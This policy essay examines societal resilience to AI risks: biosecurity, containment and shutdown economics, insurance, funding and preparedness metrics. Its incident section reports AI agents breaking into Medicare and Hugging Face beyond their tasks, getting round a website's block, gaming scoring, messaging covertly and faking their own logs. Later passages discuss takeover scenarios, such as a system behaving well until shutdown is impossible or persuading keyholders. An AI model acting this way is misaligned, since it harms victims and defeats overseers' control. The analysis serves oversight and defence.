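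However, vaccine design was already fast in the last pandemic. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorised it in December, after a trial of about 30,000 people. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days of the 11 months between the sequence's publication and authorisation.

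Testing and production took most of that time. A trial has to run until enough people in the comparison group have caught the disease to show whether the vaccine works, and side effects take time to appear. AI could save more time indirectly, by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail or by helping researchers plan a trial. It can't replace the trial, because nobody can yet use a computer model to predict reliably how a new vaccine will affect thousands of different people.

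Vaccines also have to be manufactured and distributed. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Better designs could make vaccines easier to produce or remove the need for freezing, but countries would still need factories, refrigerated transport and people to give the injections.

### Does biology favour the attacker?

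Attackers probably have the advantage at present. A virus spreads without further effort from the attacker and can evolve to escape a treatment. The defender has to detect and identify it, then protect millions of people with countermeasures that take months to make. If AI speeds up design for both sides, the attacker may benefit sooner, because the defender's slowest steps come after design.

The case for layered defence is that a contagious disease doesn't have to be stopped everywhere. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and several partial measures can achieve this together. If they work independently:

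Infections per case = starting number × (1 − effect of measure 1) × (1 − effect of measure 2) × …

The table follows an outbreak of 100 cases through ten rounds of infection, ignoring immunity. The effects are invented for illustration.

| Measures in place | Infections per case | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | About 5.9 million |
| Cleaner air (cuts spread by 30%) | 2.1 | About 167,000 |
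| Cleaner air and respirators (a further 40%) | 1.26 | About 1,000 |
| Both, plus early detection and isolation (a further 30%) | 0.88 | 28 |

Together these measures would stop the outbreak, though none would do so alone. In this respect defence is easier than in software, where an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. The argument doesn't apply to toxins, which don't spread from person to person.

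The result depends heavily on how well the measures work. If each is half as effective, every case leads to about 1.7 more and the tenth round has nearly 25,000 new cases. The measures can also fail together, for example if the same staff shortage affects testing and isolation. Layered measures can plausibly shift the balance towards defenders, but only if a country has built them to a high enough standard before the outbreak.

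Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) warns that the most important investments take years to build. For biology, it recommends mandatory DNA screening, pathogen-agnostic surveillance, stockpiles of reusable respirators, cleaner air in critical buildings and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. It also recommends that governments agree trial protocols in advance, which could reduce delays that AI cannot.

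Anthropic has a stake in these proposals because it sells models that may add to the biological risk, and public spending on resilience would make those models easier to justify. However, the framework also proposes legal obligations for large AI developers, including Anthropic. Most of its biological measures would also protect people against natural epidemics, so a government can justify them without accepting Anthropic's view of AI.

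Physical defences take a long time to build, so the think tank IFP argues for making misuse harder in the meantime, and considers DNA screening the most promising place to start. By its count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

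## Would resilience help if AI systems escaped human control?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, other agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to attack either organisation. OpenAI could still switch them off, so neither case was strictly a loss of control. But the two cases are the best evidence so far of how companies and governments respond when AI systems go beyond their instructions, and the response was mostly slow.

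### Two break-ins that nobody ordered

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability on computers it had meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. The nonprofit evaluator METR sent three researchers to investigate what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

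Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. They gained nothing from it. Most already had an answer that would have passed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but they expected a further check that OpenAI had never put in place.

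METR's figures are approximate. The researchers had six days at OpenAI to review more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. However, OpenAI's own account of the main events matches METR's.

The Medicare agent was researching public spending on health when a statistics website refused it some information, and it found a way around the block. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

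### Who noticed, who was told and who could act

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Victim noticed unaided | Yes, within days | No |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI noticed its agents' role only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An organisation that relies on AI developers to warn it may therefore get the warning after the damage is done.

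Hugging Face first tried to analyse the breach with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked work on malicious software, so it switched to another model, GLM, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Defenders should check before an emergency whether their tools will analyse malicious software. They should also keep activity records where an AI agent cannot alter them. METR found that agents had researched how to fake their own records, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small.

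The Medicare case was mainly a failure of notification. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but waited another 29 days to report it, and then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. The delay probably did little harm because the agent had finished its work months before, but nine days could have been far too long if the agent had still been spreading.

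Australian firms must already disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If the same rule had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the government would have known about the breach by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. But the rule would not have helped during the preceding eight weeks or so. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is also investigating why its own systems missed the breach.

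In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff had several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, responders traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to the hacking test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. Staff rebuilt the system and resumed testing two days later. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand that the agents were communicating.

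The alert that finally exposed the agents came at 12:03 p.m. UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting down the test until 5:37 p.m. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Under OpenAI's newer 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, staff would have had to pause the agents by 12:33 p.m. The company says it is also defining which behaviour triggers an escalation and who may order a shutdown, and is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

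### Containing a system and then removing it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), published two months before the Hugging Face attack, describes what might follow if an AI system could not simply be switched off. It separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Response plans are useful only for the first kind. For the second, the aim is to change society beforehand so that there are fewer cases in which control cannot be regained.

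Some damaging cases involve an adversary, an AI system that works to undermine human control, while others are accidents. For example, AI agents from many firms might compete for electricity or money too fast for anyone to intervene. Disconnecting the systems from each other stops this kind of accident, so it suits an automatic circuit-breaker like the ones that halt trading when share prices crash. An adversary adapts, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each kept in force until responders have verified that the system is contained.

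The severity of the response depends on how much infrastructure it disrupts.

| Class | Effect on critical infrastructure | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little; at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines | Automatic kill switches, approval by a person |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Cutting networks and access to computing | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
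| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting off power and production | Shutdowns coordinated across countries |

OpenAI's response in July would be Class 0, because it affected only the company's own systems. A government would choose Class 2 only to prevent something close to permanent human disempowerment, since cutting off power could itself harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher advises against automatic triggers for Class 2 except in extreme circumstances, because a false alarm would be a catastrophe.

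Containment stops the system from operating freely but may leave copies of it behind. If responders restore the network before removing the copies, the emergency can start again. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July. The company rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day its agents had set up a new way to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

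Finding every copy is also difficult. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. That version was inside a single company and there is no sign that it was hiding, whereas a hostile system might store itself in pieces on thousands of home computers.

Gruetzemacher discusses RAND researcher Michael Vermeer's proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down such copies. The hunter might need as much freedom to operate as its target, so a government that released one could end up with two systems it does not control. The government could instead keep some networks disconnected or replace the equipment, which is safer but prolongs the disruption.

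Recovery means restoring services and learning from the incident. Gruetzemacher would judge it partly by whether people can still change course afterwards. A government that restored every network quickly but kept its emergency powers permanently would have recovered badly by this standard.

### When the shutdown does the damage

Suppose AI agents have spread through a cloud company's data centres in one region, and officials can stop them only by disconnecting the buildings. The same data centres hold a hospital's patient records. Disconnecting them would leave doctors unable to see which patients are allergic to penicillin or when a nurse last gave a dose of morphine, but the agents may reach another region if officials wait.

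The hospital can make this choice easier by keeping a recent copy of its records on site and practising with paper. It also needs communications, such as radios, that work without the disconnected network, because many office phones now run over the internet. Officials need an independent channel too, or they may be unable to tell anyone when to reconnect. Gruetzemacher calls this kind of preparation resilience to containment.

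The benefit goes beyond the hospital, because officials can act on weaker evidence when a shutdown costs less. In simple terms, they should order one if:

Probability that the threat is real × harm that a shutdown would prevent > cost of the shutdown

Suppose that a shutdown would prevent £100 billion of harm if the threat is real. If the shutdown costs £20 billion, officials should wait until they are at least 20% sure. If hospitals, shops and banks can work offline, cutting the cost to £5 billion, they need to be only 5% sure. These thresholds double if the shutdown has only an even chance of working.

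Early evidence is usually weak, as OpenAI's staff found on 27 June, so a lower threshold could save days. It would also cause more false alarms. At exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Someone might also fake an emergency to cause disruption, much as a fake picture stopped trains in Lancaster. Officials would still need a quick way to check the evidence, and Gruetzemacher's framework leaves detection and verification for later work.

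Cloud companies could further reduce the disruption from a shutdown by running AI agents and essential services in separate buildings, with separate network connections. Officials could then disconnect the agents and leave the essential services running. Separating them is probably cheaper than preparing every hospital for a long shutdown, but it works only if the agents have stayed where the company put them.

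The length of the shutdown matters as much as its extent. A hospital with three days of fuel can cope with a two-day power cut, but hunting for hidden copies could take weeks. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital networks could severely disrupt supply chains. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but reports that no government has acted on that research.

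A shutdown can also take away AI systems that people rely on. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal use, so OpenAI could stop running it without cutting off customers. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, also took part. If OpenAI had needed to withdraw that model, businesses using it would have had to switch to another supplier or a manual fallback the same day. A company that used AI to defend its network would have had to choose between a weaker defence and a model it no longer trusted.

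### What governments have planned

Planning for AI emergencies began before the 2026 incidents. Akash Wasil and co-authors proposed it in 2024, and Gruetzemacher cites their work on the importance of detection. Researchers at RAND and the safety organisation Apollo Research published more specific response plans in 2025.

RAND also ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026 in which advances in AGI outpaced governance and players had to devise immediate and longer-term responses. Each game used one of five scenarios. Two dealt with energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and a third dealt with companies and civil society. The other two were called Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. Players then described the capabilities and playbooks (prepared plans of action) they would want for a period when public trust in institutions, the economy and technical control might all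 collapse.

The findings come from the players' feedback, so they show what players thought they needed, not whether a playbook would have improved their decisions. Still, the Hugging Face case supports the request for one. OpenAI's staff had an alarm, a correct diagnosis of its source and the technical means to stop the test three weeks before they stopped it. A written rule about when to stop might have helped them more than another monitoring tool.

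Australia has gone furthest in response to the incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government will require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misbehaviour by their systems. A new regulator will oversee security controls, test models independently and impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify victims. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

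These measures would address the late warning over Medicare but are much less relevant to a fast-moving emergency, in which somebody has to decide whether to disconnect a data centre and who will look after the hospitals that depend on it. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for societal resilience, but Gruetzemacher notes that the public cannot tell whether its plans would survive a nationwide loss of infrastructure. No country could handle a widely distributed AI system alone, because copies could keep running abroad.

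### What if the system is far more capable than its opponents?

Many people who worry about AI doubt that resilience measures would help if humans lost control of it. Gruetzemacher attributes the lack of research on emergency response to an assumption that a loss of control would be unmanageable, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares think a far more capable adversary would defeat any preparation.

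The reasoning is hard to dismiss because planners can block only the attacks they think of, and a much more intelligent system could find others. It could also read the published plans. If it understood that people would disconnect it as soon as they noticed a threat, it would have good reason to behave well until they no longer could. The first visible sign of trouble might then come too late for a shutdown to work.

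The 2026 incidents give this argument some support. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws and looked for ways to hide what they had done. But they also got in one another's way and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Hugging Face detected them, and OpenAI eventually stopped them. Systems like these can cause serious harm and still be stopped, so preparing for them is worthwhile even if the same preparations would fail against much stronger systems.

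Gruetzemacher offers a more ambitious reply, based on work by other researchers at RAND. Even a superintelligent system cannot break the laws of physics or mathematics, so defenders should rely on those limits instead of trying to outthink it. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from equipment that people control. Power stations could have a physical off switch that no software can override, and restarting them could require two people with separate keys.

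This would close off some routes to power, but a system could still persuade the people who hold the keys. Suppose it has a 20% chance of persuading each of two keyholders. If the chances are independent, it persuades both 4% of the time. If the same forged order from their manager would convince both, the chance is close to 20%. A system that could persuade each of them 90% of the time would succeed with both at least 80% of the time, however good the cryptography. Engineers also make mistakes when they turn a sound mathematical principle into a working lock. The reply therefore shows that defenders can make a takeover harder, but it is much less clear that they can make it impossible.

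Gruetzemacher also suggests that credible shutdown plans would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. This argument seems weaker. Deterrence works only if the system weighs the risk of failure much as a cautious government would. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon may have little to lose. A deterred system might also hide for longer.

The objection is weakest where there is no adversary. In what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, organisations hand over more and more work to AI over several years, people lose the skills to do it themselves, and eventually nobody can realistically switch the systems off. Manual fallbacks and regular practice directly address this by keeping it possible to switch them off.

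The argument that resilience would not help is strongest when a hidden system is much more capable than its opponents and already controls the equipment they would use to stop it. By then, a hospital's paper records might help people survive a shutdown, but nobody may be able to order the shutdown. The only reliable protection is a capability-modifying measure: not building or releasing such a system until its developers can control it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

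Between these extremes, the value of resilience depends on whether failures come early and visibly enough for people to learn from them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators called it a major warning shot that might be the last. This is a personal opinion, but one practical reason to take it seriously is that OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon. In July, one company could stop the agents by shutting down its own computers. If a model that thousands of people had downloaded carried out a similar attack, no single company could stop it that way, and the organisations under attack would have to rely much more on their own defences.

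## Who pays for resilience, and how can it be measured?

Organisations usually spend too little on defending themselves, because much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a hospital can pay £1 million for offline backups and a segmented network, which would prevent £5 million of expected harm (each possible loss multiplied by its probability). Only £0.6 million of that harm would fall on the hospital, in repairs and lost income. The other £4.4 million would fall on patients whose operations it cancels, nearby hospitals that take its ambulances, and companies that the attackers reach through its network. These defences would leave society as a whole £4 million better off but the hospital £0.4 million worse off, so the hospital doesn't buy them.

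The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also attributes underinvestment in resilience generally to the benefits being spread too widely. AI developers have a similar problem, since they would bear only part of the harm their models could cause.

### Six ways to change the hospital's decision

The hospital will buy the measure if:

Its own share of the harm avoided + rewards for buying + penalties avoided > price

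In the example, the left side is £0.4 million short. Each of the remedies in the table changes a different part of the sum.

| Remedy | What it changes | What would be enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Price to the hospital | A grant of more than £0.4 million | Also pays hospitals that would have bought the measure anyway |
| Procurement | Reward | A public contract worth more than £0.4 million to the hospital, open only to those with the measure | No influence on organisations that don't want public contracts |
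| Minimum standard | Penalty | A fine of more than £2 million, if inspectors catch one offender in five | A poor hospital may pay for it by cutting something else |
| Liability | Hospital's share of the harm | Victims recover more than about 9% of their £4.4 million | Victims have to prove who caused the harm |
| Insurance | Timing and certainty of losses | Not enough without liability | Losses that strike many clients at once |
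| Advance purchase commitment | Price of a new product | A price below £0.6 million | The product may never work |

Public funding is the most direct remedy, and it can be worthwhile even if some recipients would have paid for protection themselves. If a government gives £0.5 million to each of 100 hospitals, and 30 would have bought the measure anyway, it spends £50 million to protect 70 more hospitals, or about £0.7 million each. That is still far less than the harm avoided. Anthropic recommends that governments pay for engineers and shared security centres for operators that cannot afford their own, such as regional hospitals and water utilities.

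A minimum standard costs the government less but doesn't give anyone the money to comply. Anthropic wants binding schedules for installing patches in critical infrastructure, adjusted to what each sector can manage. A small hospital would probably need a grant to comply with such a rule. Governments can avoid compulsion by using procurement instead. The American policy on synthetic DNA works similarly, since researchers with federal money must buy from certified suppliers.

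Liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In an attack on a hospital, that may be the hospital, the maker of its software or the developer of the model the attackers used. Liability has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt paying a fraction of the damage.

Insurance on its own doesn't solve the hospital's problem. If the policy covers only the hospital's own losses, the backups save the insurer £0.6 million in expected claims, so the insurer can't afford a discount much larger than that. If the insurer charges every hospital the same premium, the hospital has even less reason to buy the backups. But if the hospital is also liable to its patients, the policy covers some of their losses too, and the discount could exceed the backups' £1 million price.

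An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, if it meets an agreed standard. Suppose a new backup system costs £20 million to develop and £0.2 million to install in each hospital. A company that expects 25 customers has to charge each one £1 million. If a government guarantees 100 sales, the company can charge £0.4 million, and hospitals will buy the system without a subsidy. These commitments suit products with high development costs, such as a broad-spectrum antiviral. They add little where the product already exists but nobody has installed it.

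### Why shared failures are hard to insure

Insurance depends on most clients not claiming at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of losing £10 million in any year. It pays £100 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, a fund of £200 million will cover the claims in more than 99.8% of years.

Now suppose that all the hospitals use the same AI system, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for all of them at once. The insurer still pays an average of £100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £10 billion in the other. Signing up more hospitals makes this worse, because each one adds £10 million to the payout in that year.

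If holding money in reserve costs 5% a year, a £200 million fund adds £10,000 to each hospital's annual premium, while a £10 billion fund adds £500,000. Moving to the larger fund would raise the premium from about £110,000 to about £600,000, even though no hospital had become more likely to suffer a loss.

The CrowdStrike outage was a small version of this. Gandhi and colleagues cite losses of more than A$1 billion in Australia alone, across banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications. An insurer that covered both a bank and an airline to spread its risk could have received claims from both on the same day. Insurers also have little data on past AI failures to help them set premiums.

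An insurer can protect itself by capping its payments or excluding failures that affect many clients, but then the hospital has no cover for the event it most needs help with. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, can spread the loss from a flood in one country across the world, but they can't do this when a model fails everywhere at once. Governments can share the largest losses, as the United States agreed to do for terrorism in 2002. But if taxpayers cover the worst case, insurers and their clients may worry less about relying on one supplier. A government could reduce this danger by charging for the guarantee and offering it only to organisations that keep a tested fallback.

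### What funders have promised and what they have spent

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest pledge. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience combined, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) adds that the pledge had no time frame.

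The foundation's later figures are much smaller. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four programmes, including AI resilience. In June Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was still finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of $25 billion.

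Some of the $130 million may not pay for resilience in the sense of adapting society. Zaremba's programme covers biological threats, cyber defence, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. Work on the models is closer to a capability-modifying intervention than to societal adaptation.

Other causes have received more money. Sources, a technology news site, lists $100 million for research on Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for work on the economic effects of AI. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million for scientific data (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). It has also announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Supporting Communities*). Resilience makes up about a fifth of these sums.

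| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | Pledged, with no deadline |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Four programmes | Expected within a year of March 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Grants close to final in June 2026 |
| OpenAI, the company | $1 billion | Cyber defence | Committed in September 2026, partly as tools and training |
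| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Safeguarding societal systems | Awarded in grants of up to £200,000 |

It is unclear how much resilience projects had received by late 2026. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's June essay as the latest news on AI resilience. In December, an AI-written article on Sina Finance reported, without citing a source, that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars. These figures also cover every cause the foundation funds, so they are weak evidence of how much went to resilience.

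The $1 billion for cyber defence comes from the company, not the foundation. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), it consists of AI tools, training and technical help, initially for essential services in the United States. This differs from $1 billion in cash because a company that gives away its own product usually spends less than the list price and may gain customers.

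The British grants are small but further along. £4 million would pay for 20 projects at £200,000 each. These grants are separate from the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend and has more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

All these sums are small compared with private investment in generative AI, which was $33.9 billion in 2024 according to the international report. The foundation's $130 million is about 0.4% of that. The difference reflects where investors expect to make money. How much society should spend on resilience depends instead on how many measures like the hospital's would prevent more harm than they cost.

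### Does resilience let developers off the hook?

Critics worry that if hospitals and schools are supposed to prepare for dangerous AI, developers will feel less pressure to make it safer. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* describes their objection that talk of resilience makes the technology seem inevitable and passes responsibility to people who had no part in building it. The paper notes that technology companies have used the word "resilience" when promoting their philanthropy and opposing regulation.

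The paper's case study gives the objection some support. The researchers searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for evidence on 16 indicators. They found the most evidence of measures that also help sell products, such as security tools and identity controls for AI agents. They found less evidence of commitments that could cost the company money, including emergency shutdowns, compensation for people its agents harm, and public reports of incidents. Microsoft's guidance also left much of the responsibility for safe use to customers. This is only one company, and a measure missing from its public documents may still exist, but other companies have similar incentives.

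Resilience can also weaken a developer's incentive to make its models safer, even when the developer acts in good faith. Suppose a model creates £500 million of expected harm, and the developer pays for 10% of any harm that occurs. A £20 million safeguard would halve the harm and save the developer £25 million, so the developer builds it. The public then pays for resilience measures that reduce the harm without the safeguard to £300 million. The safeguard now prevents £150 million of harm and saves the developer only £15 million, so the developer drops it, although it would still prevent far more harm than it costs.

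The public shouldn't respond by cancelling the resilience measures, which prevent £200 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for 14% of the harm instead of 10%, the safeguard would save it £21 million and would again be worth building. A legal duty to build the safeguard would also get it built. Resilience spending therefore makes liability and safety rules for developers more important, because it reduces the harm they have to pay for and so gives them less reason to build safeguards.

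Making developers pay for resilience would be fairer than leaving it all to taxpayers, but it wouldn't necessarily make models safer. A levy of 1% of revenue charges careful and careless developers the same rate. A levy that rose with the risk an independent evaluator found would reward developers for making safer models, if the evaluator could measure the risk well enough.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that no company can deal with the new threats alone and that they need a response from all of society, as Business Today (2026) reports. This is true, since OpenAI cannot patch a hospital's computers or recall another company's open-weight model. The view is also convenient for a developer, because it shares the responsibility with others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resilience as work for companies, governments and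 others together, without choosing between them.

Anthropic's framework is detailed, which makes it a better test of whether a developer means this. It would require large developers to test their models, publish the risks and accept outside evaluation, and it would not shield compliant developers from lawsuits. But governments would pay for most of the resilience measures. The framework therefore answers the objection that resilience replaces rules for developers, but only partly answers the objection that the public bears the cost.

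There seems to be no direct evidence on whether resilience spending has weakened pressure on developers. But the OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest, because most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, worth around $130 billion in March 2026. Its grants could shrink if regulation or a serious accident reduced the company's value, so governments have good reason not to rely on it as their main source of money for resilience.

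### Measuring a country's preparedness

An early version of the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, had three parts: vulnerability, resilience capital and transformation potential. The full paper kept vulnerability, meaning background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, and replaced the other two with short-term coping capacity and longer-term adaptive capacity. Adaptive capacity now includes the ability to transform a system in a lasting way.

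Nobody can observe these capacities directly, so assessors use indicators, measurable things that should rise or fall with the capacity. They start with one threat and trace how it would cause harm. For each category, they look for a condition that would affect the outcome and for recent, reliable data on it. The data can come from official statistics, experts or the organisations' own answers to a questionnaire.

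A poor indicator can pass the last step and fail the others. In a trial assessment of Australia, Gandhi and colleagues used the number of people with accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals. That number, 1.8 million, is easy to obtain, but most of those people probably couldn't help a hospital under cyberattack.

A hypothetical country wants to prepare its 100 hospitals for AI-assisted ransomware and assess their resilience. Attackers would enter a hospital's network through an unpatched flaw, spread through it and lock the patient records, and the hospital would cancel treatment until it recovered.

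| Category | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospitals using software that its maker no longer supports | 40 |
| Vulnerability | Hospitals with no paper or offline copy of current records | 85 |
| Coping capacity | Hospitals that restored their records within two days in a test | 30 |
| Coping capacity | Typical time to install an urgent patch | 45 days |
| Adaptive capacity | Hospitals with a funded plan to replace unsupported software | 20 |
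| Adaptive capacity, transformative | Hospitals using AI to find and fix flaws across their networks | 5 |

The table shows where the gaps are, but the health ministry also needs to estimate what closing each one would achieve. Suppose attackers break into 20 hospitals a year. The 30% that can restore their records lose two days each, and the others lose 14 days. The country then loses 208 hospital-days of normal service a year:

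20 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 14) = 208

If the ministry doubles the number of hospitals that can restore their records, the loss falls to 136 days. If it speeds up patching instead, and this cuts break-ins from 20 to 16, the loss falls only to 166 days. If both options cost the same, the backups are the better purchase. The framework can supply the figure of 30 hospitals, but the effect of faster patching has to come from other evidence.

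A good result is also hard to define. Gandhi and colleagues had no agreed standard for Australia and did not try to calculate an overall score. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show whether a country is better prepared than others but not whether it is prepared enough. One such index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of the country's government bodies met the required security practices in 2024, a contrast that an overall score could have hidden.

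The researchers suggest that AI developers could also use the framework to set stricter safeguards in countries that are less prepared. This seems less promising for cyberattacks, because attackers are often in a different country from the hospital they target, and stricter safeguards in the hospital's country would not stop them.

### Activity, capacity and outcomes

A government can report on its resilience programme by measuring activity, capacity and outcomes. Activity is what people did, such as buying backup software for 80 hospitals. Capacity is what they can now do, such as restoring records within two days at 30 of those hospitals. Outcomes are what happened in real attacks, such as how many days of treatment patients lost.

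Activity is the easiest measure to count, but also the easiest to mistake for success. If 80 hospitals have the software and only 30 can restore their records with it, counting purchases will give a much better impression than testing recovery. Money spent is an even less direct measure, and the Microsoft study measured what a company disclosed, which may differ from what it did. Capacity is much better evidence, although crisis exercises show that passing a test doesn't guarantee a good response in a real emergency.

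Outcomes matter most, but serious attacks are rare, and their number depends on the attackers as well as the defences. Suppose a country expects five major hospital attacks a year. Even if a new measure has no effect, there is about a one-in-eight chance of two or fewer attacks the next year, and a minister could credit the measure for a drop that was due to chance. Health ministries could learn more by pooling results from several countries, or by introducing the measure in a random half of their hospitals first.

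*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* similarly proposes checking whether companies that score well on its indicators have fewer or less serious incidents. This would be valuable, but a company that reports its incidents honestly could look worse than one that hides them, so researchers would also need incident data from sources other than the companies.

The international report finds little concrete evidence so far on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. Many are at an early stage, and nobody has evaluated them systematically. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are much less so. The report warns that a measure that works in one place may not work in another with a different language or income level.

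Evidence on these measures is sparse, but research on disasters, climate and health suggests that similar preparations reduce vulnerability and speed up recovery. The sparse evidence is a reason to begin with measures that are useful against many threats, such as tested backups, and to be more cautious about expensive ones that would help only in a particular kind of AI emergency.

Too little is spent on evidence about resilience, for the same reason that too little is spent on resilience. If a hospital spends £200,000 on a careful trial of its backups, every other hospital can use the results for free, so few hospitals will pay for such a trial. Public funders could run trials themselves, or require hospitals that receive grants for new equipment to measure their recovery times before and after installing it.
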